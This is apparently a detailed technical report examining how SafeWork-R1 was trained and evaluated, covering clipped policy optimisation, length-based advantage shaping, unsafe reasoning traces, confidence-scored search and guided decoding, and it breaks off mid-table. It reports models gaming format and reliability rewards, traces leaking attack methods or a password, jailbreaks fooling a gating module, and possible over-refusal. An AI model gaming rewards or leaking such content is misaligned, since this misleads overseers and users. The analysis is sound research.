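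The algorithm starts by computing each answer's advantage, A, which is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and two answers earn 1 while six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the good answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the bad ones −0.25. Training then makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. Subtracting the average is essential. When Liu and colleagues used the raw rewards instead, their model ended up worse than before training.

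Next comes the probability ratio, r, which is the new model's probability of giving an answer divided by the old model's. If r is 1.5, the answer has become one and a half times as likely. CPGD takes the natural logarithm of this ratio and multiplies it by the advantage. It also computes a second version in which the log-ratio cannot leave a fixed range, which is the clipping, and uses whichever result is lower:

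Φ = min( ln r · A, clip(ln r) · A )

With a clipping range of 0.2, CPGD clips the log-ratio to between ln 0.8 = −0.223 and ln 1.2 = 0.182. For a good answer with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped result is ln 1.5 = 0.405 and the clipped one is 0.182, so CPGD uses 0.182. Making the answer even more likely would not raise this number, so the answer no longer contributes to the update. This limits how far one lucky success can move the model in a single update.

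With an advantage of −1, the same ratio gives −0.405 without clipping and −0.182 with it. The lower number is now −0.405, so the cap does not apply. This makes sense because the bad answer has become more likely, and training needs to reverse that. If the ratio were 0.5, the bad answer would already be much less likely than before, and the cap would stop training from suppressing it further.

GRPO, the algorithm that the laboratory used for its value verifier, uses the same kind of clipping but multiplies the advantage by the ratio itself instead of by its logarithm. This changes how strongly each answer affects the model's update. The table gives the strength of that effect relative to an answer with a ratio of 1.

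| Advantage | Ratio | CPGD's result, Φ | Push in CPGD | Push in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 10 | −2.303 | 1 | 10 |

In GRPO, a bad answer that has somehow become ten times as likely pushes ten times as hard. A few such answers can dominate an update and wreck the model, which Liu and colleagues call training collapse. In CPGD the push stays the same however large the ratio gets, because the slope of a logarithm falls as its argument rises. (Both algorithms apply all this to each token, a word or piece of a word, rather than to whole answers.)

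The last part of CPGD's objective is the policy drift penalty. CPGD maximises the average of Φ minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models. This divergence is the average of ln(old probability / new probability) over the old model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty pulls the new model back when it has moved too far from the old one, for example because the optimiser continues in the direction of earlier updates. Clipping cannot do this because it only stops a response from contributing to the update.

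GRPO's standard penalty measures the distance to a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training began. CPGD measures only the distance to the model before the latest update, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Liu and colleagues found that adding a fixed reference lowered their scores, but they tested only mathematics and science. For safety, penalising distance from the starting model might help preserve whatever good behaviour it already had, but the formula that the laboratory gives for SafeWork-R1 includes no such penalty.

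The evidence for CPGD comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained on 15,616 mathematics problems with images, rewarding correct answers and the required format. They averaged its scores on six benchmarks, with the original model's score set to 1. Training with CPGD raised the average to 1.11, and training with GRPO raised it to 1.06. The comparison may favor CPGD somewhat, because they ran GRPO without its usual reference penalty and scored each model at the end of training, so a late collapse counted in full. Two modified forms of GRPO also stayed stable in their experiments, one with an extra limit on large ratios and one with the drift penalty.

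Liu and colleagues also removed CPGD's parts one at a time. The score was still 1.11 without the drift penalty, but it fell to 0.86 without clipping because the model's responses shrank to almost nothing. Some contained little more than the marker that opens the reasoning section, which was apparently enough to earn the format reward. SafeWork-R1's training also has a format reward, so clipping probably matters there too.

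The laboratory writes that CPGD gives "consistently superior model performance" compared with GRPO and similar algorithms. It reports no such comparison for SafeWork-R1, which is ten times as large as the model in that test and was trained using judges that make mistakes. This evidence makes CPGD a reasonable choice, but nobody has shown that SafeWork-R1 would have been worse with GRPO or a similar algorithm.

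The laboratory also built its own training software, SafeWork-T1, which runs the model and its verifiers on the same processors. *SafeWork-R1* reports that the software had been used for the 7B model and that the laboratory still planned to extend it to others. OpenDILab's *LightRFT*, an open framework developed with the laboratory's safety centre, offers both CPGD and GRPO and shares two feature names with SafeWork-T1, so it may be derived from that software.

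## Training for shorter reasoning, and evidence from inside the model

Anyone who runs SafeWork-R1 can read its reasoning trace as well as its answer, so a refusal in the answer does little good if the trace explains how to make chlorine gas. Shanghai AI Lab writes in *SafeWork-R1* that reasoning models are safer in their answers than in their traces, and it gives this gap as the reason for SafeLadder's third stage, safe-and-efficient reinforcement learning. It justifies shorter reasoning with the saying "the more one talks, the more one is likely to make ..."

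### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured the gap in DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the base of one of SafeWork-R1's sister models. They gave both models harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge each trace and each answer using the same instructions. The table shows the percentage of traces and answers judged safe.

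| Test set | DeepSeek-R1: traces | DeepSeek-R1: answers | 70B model: traces | 70B model: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (breaches of regulations and company policies) | 48.5 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 4.8 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| Code interpreter (misuse of code tools) | 38.9 | 49.6 | 35.0 | 43.2 |
| WildGuard (jailbreaks) | 18.9 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 28.7 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in every comparison, by between 2 and 14 points. But these figures don't support the laboratory's claim that models faced with harmful requests "usually" produce sensitive reasoning and then a safe response. On WildGuard, 81.1% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 66.8% of its answers were unsafe. If every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, only about 18% of the unsafe traces ended in a safe answer. The pattern may be more common in a model like SafeWork-R1, which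 has already learned to give safe answers, but the laboratory doesn't report measuring it.

Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of hidden risk. In the first, the model works through harmful methods in its reasoning before refusing. When a user asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, it considered phishing and attacks through outside suppliers, then noted that this was illegal and refused. In the second, the model identifies the danger early and looks for a safer way to help, but mentions some related information in the process. When asked how to reword articles to get past plagiarism checkers, it considered legitimate ways to paraphrase. The first kind is worse because the trace contains information an attacker could use.

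The same thing happens with images. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a request, similar to the padlocked shed example, about a locked electrical distribution box. The trace gave detailed instructions for bypassing the lock, but the answer recommended contacting a professional. A safety judge that reads only the request and the answer would tend to accept this, and one that reads the trace but can't see the picture couldn't identify what the lock protects. Traces can also leak secrets. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, says the model sometimes revealed a password in its trace while checking whether the user had guessed it.

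Measurements of this gap depend on judges that are worse at judging traces than answers. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judges, 14 of 18 models did best on requests, second best on answers, and worst on traces.

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the traces of 19 reasoning models. They collected responses to 1,128 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to split each trace into small units of meaning and label them. Directly harmful content made up 33.5% of the 70B DeepSeek model's traces and 1.9% of Qwen3-32B's. Models with more harmful content in their traces also gave riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' figures, in which unsafe traces and unsafe answers mostly occur together.

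It is less clear that longer responses lead to more mistakes. Gao and colleagues gave each model a complexity score that rises with the length of its responses and sentences. Models with higher scores tended to give less risky answers, with a correlation of about −0.53. These models also differ in size and training, so length may not be the cause. Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because they can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, but safer in the mid-sized models.

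### How CALE favours short responses

The laboratory's main tool for shortening the model's reasoning is CALE, short for Conditional Advantage for Length-based Estimation. CALE sorts the model's responses to a question by length, divides them into a long half and a short half, and adjusts each one's advantage:

advantage of a short response = A + ½ × α × (average reward of the long responses)

advantage of a long response = A − ½ × α × (its own reward)

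Here A is the usual advantage, reward minus average reward, as calculated in Dr. GRPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm. The weight α controls how strongly training favors brevity, and the laboratory set it to 0.05.

Suppose there are two long responses, one correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with a reward of 0. Their average is 0.5, so each short response gains ½ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The long correct response loses ½ × 0.05 × 1 = 0.025. The long wrong one has no reward to lose, so it loses nothing. If the two short responses also score 1 and 0, the results are:

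| Response | Reward | A | Adjustment | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1 | +0.5 | +0.0125 | +0.5125 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | +0.0125 | −0.4875 |
| Long, correct | 1 | +0.5 | −0.025 | +0.475 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The two halves are the same size, so the adjustments add up to zero. CALE moves a little credit from long responses to short ones, but correctness still matters far more than brevity. The short wrong response gains as much as the short correct one, so training discourages it slightly less than the long wrong one.

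The effect depends on how well the long responses do. If all four responses are correct, A is zero, which leaves only the adjustment of +0.025 for the short responses and −0.025 for the long ones. In that case, CALE trains the model only to be brief. If both long responses are wrong, CALE does nothing. This is mostly sensible, but if the long responses are right and the short ones wrong, CALE still shifts advantage towards the short ones, raising theirs from −0.5 to −0.475, although the question evidently needed the longer reasoning.

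The laboratory also encourages brevity by lowering the reward for a correct response as its length increases, which the example leaves out. With the usual setting for this penalty, a correct response of average length scores 0.95. One a standard deviation longer scores about 0.93, and one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.97.

Two months after the SafeWork-R1 report, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on SafeWork-R1, published a more general method than CALE in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*. The method splits responses into two halves, by length or another measure, and compares each response with its own half and with the other half. CALE is the special case that splits by length, counts the two comparisons equally, and gives long responses a weight of 0.95 in the comparison with the other half. In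 one mathematics test, a different length-based version cut the average response from 1,522 tokens with Dr. GRPO to 1,008, while accuracy fell from 55.7% to 55.3%. This suggests that a model can drop much of its reasoning with little loss of accuracy, at least in mathematics. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on logic, but not on safety.

The laboratory applied CALE and the length penalty only to general questions. For questions about safety and values, it used standard GRPO with scores from the verifiers. It also used CPGD to keep the training stable. Nothing in this stage therefore directly favours a short trace on a safety question, such as one about bleach and limescale remover. Any brevity there would have to carry over from subjects such as mathematics, which is possible because a model's style often spreads from one kind of task to another.

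CALE also measures only the length of a response, not its content. In the United Nations example, a shorter trace might have left out either the methods of attack or the later thought that the request was illegal. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) takes the more direct approach of training on the safety of the reasoning itself, and reports no sign that the reasoning got worse. The risk is that a model rewarded for the content of its trace may learn to write a harmless-looking one.

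### Whether shorter reasoning is safer

The laboratory bases its claim that "efficiency improves safety" mainly on a comparison between a model trained with the efficiency objective and one trained without it. The model trained with the objective did better on safety and value benchmarks, by what the laboratory calls "a notable margin". In a separate test that limited how many tokens the models could use, the model with safe-and-efficient training beat an ordinary version at every budget, with the largest gains at a budget ratio of about 0.5.

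If the two models in the first comparison had otherwise identical training, and the margin is larger than the usual variation between training runs, then adding the objective made the model safer. But shorter reasoning may not be the reason, because the objective changes which general responses the model learns from, and this could affect its behaviour on safety questions in other ways. The laboratory does not report how long the two models' traces were on harmful requests, or how many of those traces contained unsafe text, although the stage was meant to reduce such text.

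Researchers could isolate the effect of length by making one finished model reason both briefly and at length about the same harmful requests. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an earlier study did something like this and found that forcing models to shorten their traces could make their answers less harmful. This is better evidence for the laboratory's idea than its own comparison, though the study used other models and imposed the limit from outside rather than through training.

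Training or modifying a model to reason briefly has often had the opposite effect. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of shortening reasoning and compared each modified model with its original. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The first column of figures gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests that the model handled safely, and the second gives how often it completed harmful tasks as an agent (lower is safer).

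| Version | Handled safely | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 |
| L1, "exact" version | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| L1, "max" version | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Told to "be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues' own method | 65.0 | 55.4 |

All five shortened versions handled fewer of the harmful requests safely. With 400 requests, a difference of three or four points could be chance, but ten points probably isn't. The biggest losses came from L1, which is the closest of these methods to CALE because it uses reinforcement learning. A shortened version of QwQ-32B-Preview also fell, from 64.2% to 54.2%, but Zeng and colleagues' own method, designed to preserve safety, raised another 8-billion-parameter model from 71.5% to 82.2%. They conclude that shorter reasoning does not by itself make a model less safe, and that the damage depends on the method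 used to shorten it.

SafeLadder's third stage keeps training on safety questions while it shortens the reasoning, which may be why it avoided such losses. But this does not explain why the model with the efficiency objective did better than the one without it, if both had the same safety training.

Safety scores can also rise because a model has become less capable. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied methods that save memory rather than shorten reasoning, and found that most of the apparent safety gains came from weaker reasoning. The models still tried to answer harmful requests but failed to produce anything usable. This explanation fits SafeWork-R1 less well, since the efficiently trained model also did better in the test with limited tokens.

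Most of the safety gain probably doesn't depend on this stage. The laboratory mentions only supervised fine-tuning and M³-RL when describing how it trained the sister model based on InternVL3-78B. That model's score on SIUO, the test of harmless-looking pairs of images and text, rose from 44.2% to 86.3%.

### Measuring information inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, for each token it reads or writes. To find out when safety enters the model's reasoning, the laboratory compared these representations with safe answers using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For example, seeing people with umbrellas tells you something about whether it is raining, but the result of a coin toss doesn't, so the mutual information between the toss and the rain is zero.

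The method comes from *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (June 2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SafeWork-R1. The researchers analysed reasoning models on 100 mathematics problems. At each token of a response, they took the model's last-layer representation and estimated how much information it shared with the model's representation of the correct answer. Mutual information is hard to calculate for such long lists of numbers, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, which is high when items that are similar by one measure also tend to be similar by the other.

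Most tokens had low, steady values, but a few had much higher ones. Qian and colleagues count a value m as a peak if

m > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the tokens fall below. If these were 0.10 and 0.14, for example, any value above 0.20 would be a peak. Between 0.5% and 5% of tokens qualified, depending on the model. When Qian and colleagues converted the representations at the peaks back into words, they often got "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which tend to come where a model reflects or moves on to a new step. The peaks were weaker in the corresponding models without reasoning training.

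Qian and colleagues then tested whether these words matter. They stopped the model from writing some of them by setting their probability to zero, and its accuracy in mathematics fell considerably. Blocking the same number of other words had little effect. The decline was not perfectly steady, partly because a model that could not write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. This is evidence that the words affect accuracy, but not that the peaks do, and Qian and colleagues say the cause of the peaks remains largely unexplored.

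They also prove that the upper bound on a model's chance of error falls as its representations together carry more information about the correct answer. The proof counts only the information each token adds to the tokens before it. The peaks come from measuring each token separately, so a peak may repeat information the model already had.

To apply the method to safety, the laboratory needed references to use in place of correct answers. It had GPT-4o respond to a range of safety-related questions, then used its own safety verifier to select the safe responses as references. Sharp peaks appeared again, and the words most associated with them included "Remember", "Always", "Legal", "Unauthorized" and "Safety".

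The word counts come from SafeWork-R1-Qwen2.5VL-7B, the smallest sister model, which has about a tenth of the main model's parameters. The laboratory also compared versions of this model trained in different ways. Safe-and-efficient training added words such as "Avoid", "Professional" and "Legal" to the peaks and made "Remember" and "Always" more common there. The efficiency objective also made "However" and "But" less common.

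The laboratory welcomes the drop in words such as "but" and "however" because they might turn a response away from caution, though they might equally turn it towards caution, as in "However, this would be illegal." Qian and colleagues also include "but" among the words they use to prompt a model to keep reasoning. The drop could mean that the model reasons more directly, or that it reconsiders less often.

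### A safety mindset or a cautious style

The laboratory infers from these peaks that the model "spontaneously focuses on safety-oriented concepts", and that this steers it towards safer responses. It says SafeWork-R1 has an "intrinsic safety mindset" and sometimes shows "safety aha moments", which it defines as "spontaneous insights indicative of deeper safety reasoning".

The paper's main example of an aha moment is a question about snowboarding. A user asks how to improve balance and control, and includes a picture of someone doing a trick in a city. In its reasoning trace, the model mentions the rider's helmet, the importance of safety gear and the urban setting. It then gives ordinary advice on technique and warns that snowboarding in a city is risky and may not be legal everywhere. This is a good response, and a model that ignored the picture could not have given it. "Spontaneous" is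 an odd word for it, though, because M³-RL rewarded the model for mentioning the key elements of an image and for handling risk, and the safety verifier has a label for safe answers that contain a warning.

The peaks may also have a simpler explanation. Safe responses from GPT-4o probably contain many phrases like "Remember to wear a helmet" and "Always follow local laws," and SafeWork-R1 has learned to write similar ones. When it is about to write one, its representation may resemble the reference because the two texts share a cautious style, even if the model has not recognised any particular danger. This is especially likely if the laboratory used the last layer, as Qian and colleagues did, because that layer directly determines the next word. The safety verifier also helped train the model before choosing the references, so any bias it has toward warnings would affect both the model's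 responses and the references.

The laboratory could test this with two other sets of references, one that gives the same kinds of warnings about unrelated subjects and one that opens with a warning and then provides harmful instructions. If the peaks stayed just as high, they would reflect style more than safety.

Even peaks that reflect safety might not cause safe answers. The model could decide early whether to help, and the cautious words could follow from that decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found evidence of this in four open models. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would refuse from the representation of the first token in a trace. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, it ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. Sentences in the traces that looked like deliberation about safety had very little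 influence on the final response. If an early decision shapes both the trace and the answer, that could also explain why Gao and colleagues found that risky traces and risky answers go together.

To show that the peaks matter, researchers would need an intervention like Qian and colleagues'. The simplest version would be to block the model from writing "Remember", "Avoid" and their close synonyms, then check whether it gives more dangerous answers than when equally common neutral words are blocked. The judge would have to look for dangerous content, because a judge that rewards warnings would give the answers lower scores just for lacking them.

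A more precise experiment would change the representation at a peak without changing the vocabulary, for example by replacing it with one from a response in which the model gave harmful help. If this often turned safe answers into unsafe ones, and the same change at randomly chosen tokens did not, the peaks would be part of what makes the model safe. The laboratory reports no intervention of either kind. It would also need to try one on the 72-billion-parameter model, since the published word counts cover only the small one.

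## Searching with stated confidence, and guiding answers as they are written

After three stages that train the model to answer from what it already knows, SafeLadder's fourth stage, deliberative search reinforcement learning, teaches it to look things up. Shanghai AI Lab argues that most search systems collect too much material and give users a long report in which reliable facts are hard to tell from noise. The lab wanted a model that searches for the key facts its reasoning needs and indicates how far the user should trust the result.

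The model can think, search for a list of sources, or read one of them, and it gives a confidence score after each action. *Deliberative Searcher* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the laboratory, describes the same method in more detail, with scores from 1 to 10. In one example, the question is how many more layers the language model BERT base has than the original transformer, an earlier design. The model searched for BERT, found that it has 12 layers, and gave a confidence of 4. A search for the original transformer returned ambiguous results, and the score fell to 2. The model then read a source that said the original transformer has 6 layers, and the score rose to 8. It checked one more source and answered, correctly, that the difference is 6, with a confidence of 9.

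A user can learn something from that dip to 2, but the training does not directly encourage it, because Yin and colleagues reward only the confidence attached to the final answer. They list this as a limitation. Asking for the extra scores seems to do no harm. *DualStake* (2026) had another search agent, Search-R1, answer a similar request after each retrieval, and without further training the agent performed about as well as before.

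### A weight that adjusts itself

A model rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to admit doubt, because a confident mistake costs it no more than a hesitant one. The laboratory therefore added a second goal, reliability. In Yin and colleagues' version, an answer counts as reliable if it is correct and has a confidence of at least 5, or if it is wrong and has a confidence below 5. Training should make the model as accurate as possible while keeping its reliability at 0.9 or more:

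maximise R(θ) subject to U(θ) ≥ 0.9

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, R for its average reward and U for its average reliability. Reinforcement learning needs a single quantity to increase, so the laboratory combines the two using a multiplier, λ:

L(θ, λ) = R(θ) + λ (U(θ) − 0.9)

After each update to the model, the algorithm also updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ × exp(β (0.9 − U))

The step size β controls how fast λ changes. The laboratory starts λ at 0.01. If reliability is 0.5 and β is 1, the new λ is 0.01 × e^0.4, or about 0.015, so reliability counts half as much again in the next update. If reliability were 0.95, λ would shrink by about 5%. (The step size of 1 is only for illustration. Yin and colleagues used 0.1, which would raise λ by about 4% in the first case.)

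The laboratory argues that setting the balance by hand usually makes training unstable. Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it for accuracy and format alone for the first quarter of the run, then added the reliability reward, either with the adjustable λ or with λ fixed at 0.1. With the fixed weight, the model soon marked almost every answer as uncertain, which is an easy way to earn the reward when most answers are wrong. With the adjustable weight, the model also shifted toward marking answers as uncertain at first, but it recovered, and its accuracy ended up about 10 points higher. They tried only one fixed weight, so a better-chosen one might have worked.

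The adjustable weight, λ, may also have a flaw, because it can grow without limit while reliability stays below 0.9. In Yin and colleagues' formula, an answer in the right format scores 0.1, plus 0.9 if it is correct, plus λ if it is reliable. The table shows the total at two values of λ.

| Answer | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| Right but unsure | 1.00 | 1.0 |
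| Wrong and unsure | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Wrong but sure | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Once λ passes 0.9, a wrong answer marked unsure earns more than a right answer marked unsure. A model whose best guess has less than an even chance of being right would then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer marked unsure. This does not seem to have happened in Yin and colleagues' experiment, since accuracy and λ rose together later in training. But the risk is a reason not to set the target higher than an honest model can reach.

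The reward also treats a confidence of 6 the same as a confidence of 10, so a score of 9 doesn't necessarily mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes a similar search model and uses a finer measure, expected calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is correct.

### Fewer confident mistakes

The laboratory tested the trained models on 2Wiki, MuSiQue, GAIA and xbench-deepsearch, four benchmarks of questions that require research. The last two involve searching the live web through Google. Averaged over the four, SafeWork-R1's accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.26 for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 0.43 for the base model to 0.08 for SafeWork-R1. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 0.49, but its share of confident but wrong answers was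 0.46.

In *SafeWork-R1*, the laboratory gives accuracy, reliability and the share of confident mistakes for each model. Those three numbers are enough to work out what happened to every 100 answers:

| Model | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong and unsure | Wrong but sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 0 | 5 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24 | 2 | 31 | 43 |
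| SafeWork-R1 | 26 | 17 | 49 | 8 |
| SafeWork-R1-Qwen2.5VL-7B | 7 | 21 | 70 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 expressed confidence in 95% of its answers, but only about half of those were right, so its stated confidence was almost useless to users. SafeWork-R1 expressed confidence in 34% of its answers, and about three-quarters of those were right. This improved on its base model, which expressed confidence in 67% and was right on little more than a third of those. But SafeWork-R1 gave hardly any more answers that were both confident and correct than its base model did. Almost all of its additional correct answers came with a warning that they might be wrong.

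Whether this makes it more useful than a stronger model depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. Per 100 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 more than SafeWork-R1 that were confident and correct, but also 18 more that were confident and wrong. If answers marked unsure are worth nothing, SafeWork-R1 is more useful when a confident mistake does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a confident correct answer does good. That is probably true for questions about mixing household chemicals, but less clearly so for trivia questions.

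A model can also score high on reliability by getting most answers wrong and marking them as unsure. On GAIA, the 7B sister model had an accuracy of only 0.15 but a reliability of 0.89, the highest of any model on that benchmark. A model with the same accuracy that marked every answer as unsure would have scored 0.85. The 7B model marked only about 6 answers in 100 as sure, so nearly all of its reliability came from wrong answers marked as unsure. On 2Wiki, it got 55% of the questions right, but its reliability was only 0.59, mostly because it marked 38 answers in 100 as unsure when they were right.

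The main model's average reliability was 0.75, compared with the 0.57 it would have scored by marking everything as unsure. The training aimed for 0.9, which the model did not reach on any of the four benchmarks.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the fourth stage, because the laboratory compares the finished model with the original Qwen model, and the gain in accuracy includes whatever the earlier stages contributed. The comparison between the 7B model and rival search models is also flawed. On 23 July 2025, Yin and colleagues withdrew the first version of their paper because inconsistent base models had made its comparisons unfair. Their 7B searcher had started from a model already trained at the laboratory, while the rivals were built on ordinary Qwen models. The SafeWork-R1 report came out the next day with the same scores as the withdrawn version, for both the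 laboratory's models and the rivals, on all four benchmarks.

A later version of Yin and colleagues' paper includes a better experiment, which removes any difference in searching skill by giving the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B the same documents that the trained model had found. On GAIA and xbench-deepsearch together, the untrained model's accuracy was 24% with these documents, up from about 19% when it did its own searching. The trained model reached 35%. So training helped the model find better sources, but helped it more in using them. Confident mistakes made up 29% of the untrained model's answers and 7% of the trained model's.

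On the other three benchmarks in the same experiment, which include the older question set HotpotQA, reliability barely changed. It was 0.74 without training and 0.73 with it, even though confident mistakes fell from 0.23 to 0.09, because training had mostly replaced unjustified confidence with unjustified doubt. The reliability score counts both errors equally, but for many purposes unjustified doubt is less harmful, since a user can check a doubtful answer but may act on a confident one.

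Yin and colleagues also used the scores to weight votes when the model answers the same question several times. With 16 attempts, weighting each answer by its confidence gave an accuracy of 0.620, against 0.611 for a simple majority vote. The gain is small, but weighted voting matched the 16-attempt majority vote with only four attempts. This suggests that the scores contain some information beyond a general tendency to doubt.

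All these tests used only text, although the model also accepts images. They measured only whether the model finds correct facts. None of the four benchmarks tests how it responds to a harmful request when it can search the web, though accurate search could also help someone who wants to make chlorine gas.

### Choosing each passage as the model writes

Search gives the model new information, but the laboratory also built a way to control what the finished model writes. It trained three "principled value models" to score unfinished answers for safety, values and knowledge. (In reinforcement learning, a value model predicts a future reward, so only one of the three is about human values.)

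Each value model learns from complete answers that already have a score. It receives only the beginning of an answer and predicts the score of the whole, and training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. If answers that begin "Sure, here is the method" are usually unsafe, the safety value model learns to give that opening a low score. The system can then reject the opening before the language model has written anything dangerous.

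For each request, a small gating module sets how much weight to give safety, values and knowledge. The main model generates four candidate continuations, looking 100 steps ahead. The system multiplies each candidate's three scores by the weights, adds the results and keeps the candidate with the highest total. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose someone asks for a story in which a chemist explains how to make chlorine gas. One continuation describes the method, while another writes the scene and leaves the method out. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

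| Continuation | Safety | Values | Knowledge | Total if safety has weight 0.8 | Total if knowledge has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the method | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Leaves the method out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The two remaining weights are 0.1 each. If the gating module classifies the request as dangerous, the system picks the harmless scene. If it classifies the request as an ordinary chemistry question, the system picks the recipe, even though the safety model scored it 0.1. A jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request could therefore defeat the guidance by causing the gating module alone to misclassify it.

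The laboratory tested the system on its own prompts, 1,000 for safety, 2,200 for values and 4,700 for knowledge:

| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, scored by a verifier | 77.1 | 93.8 |
| Values, scored by a verifier | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Knowledge, scored by a verifier | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| Knowledge, percentage correct by fixed rules | 49.2 | 54.3 |

Guidance raises the safety score by a large margin from 77.1. If the score is the percentage of safe answers, the model answered about 229 of the 1,000 prompts unsafely without guidance and about 62 with it. The laboratory may have chosen especially difficult prompts, since SafeWork-R1 averages 89.2% on public safety benchmarks. Even so, 77.1 is low for a model whose safety is supposed to be intrinsic. The guidance is an outside check on the model's output, much like the added safeguards that the laboratory's researchers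 elsewhere call "Make AI Safe".

The safety score also comes from a verifier, so guidance may partly work by finding answers that the verifier happens to score highly. The knowledge results give some reassurance, because they were scored by fixed rules, which do not share a trained judge's biases. Under those rules, guidance produced about 240 more correct answers. The safety results have no comparable check. The laboratory observes that guidance steers the model towards "safe or refusal-oriented responses" from the start, so some of the safety gain may come from over-refusal, for which it gives no figure here.

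Guidance also takes more computation, because the model writes four candidates for every passage it keeps. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use that computation: the model writes several complete answers and a judge picks one. The laboratory concedes that guidance has no decisive advantage in knowledge, especially compared with best-of-N using the same amount of computation. It suggests that safe answers to a dangerous request tend to look alike, which makes them easy for a value model to recognise, while a good factual answer can take many forms.

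The laboratory gives no best-of-N score for safety, although that simpler method might do well. If each answer independently had a 77.1% chance of being safe, a perfect judge choosing among four could find a safe one 99.7% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a prompt that draws one unsafe answer will often draw another. Without a best-of-N score for comparison, the rise to 93.8 shows that extra computation and a judge make the model safer, but not that choosing passage by passage is the best way to use them.

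### Letting users edit the reasoning

The laboratory also lets people correct the model's reasoning trace directly, through an interface similar to "Track Changes" in a word processor. For example, a pupil who sees that the model has used the wrong formula in a physics problem can change it in the trace instead of explaining the mistake in another message. The software locates the edit, a smaller language model shortens the corrected reasoning to a brief hint, and SafeWork-R1 tries the original question again with the hint attached. On questions from the school science benchmark ScienceQA that the model had first answered wrongly, one round of editing corrected 97.10% of answers, compared with 94.31% for ordinary dialogue. After four rounds, the figures were 99.05% and 98.05%. The difference was larger when the laboratory repeated questions later. The model got over 90% right when given the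 final corrected trace, and about 60% when given the whole earlier conversation. But the method depends on a user who can find the faulty step, and a hint based on correct reasoning may give away much of the answer.

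## Benchmark scores before and after training

Shanghai AI Lab's main evidence that safety and ability rose together is a comparison of test scores before and after training. The "before" scores are from the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *SafeWork-R1* reports both scores for twelve tests, six of safety or values and six of general ability. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

### Safety and values

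The laboratory used these tests:

- MM-SafetyBench, by Xin Liu and colleagues, combines harmful requests with images that may help them get past a model's safety training.
- MSSBench, by Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues, asks about activities that the image shows to be either safe or unsafe. The question about snowboarding in a city comes from this test. The laboratory used only the part that consists of ordinary chat.
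- SIUO, by Siyin Wang and colleagues, is the test of texts and images that are risky only in combination.
- XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, checks for over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process on a computer.
- FLAMES, by Kexin Huang and colleagues, asks adversarial questions about values in Chinese. The score is the share of answers rated completely harmless.
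- M³oralBench, by Bei Yan and colleagues, asks multiple-choice questions about moral situations in pictures. Its three parts cover judging behaviour, classifying the moral issue and choosing a response.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
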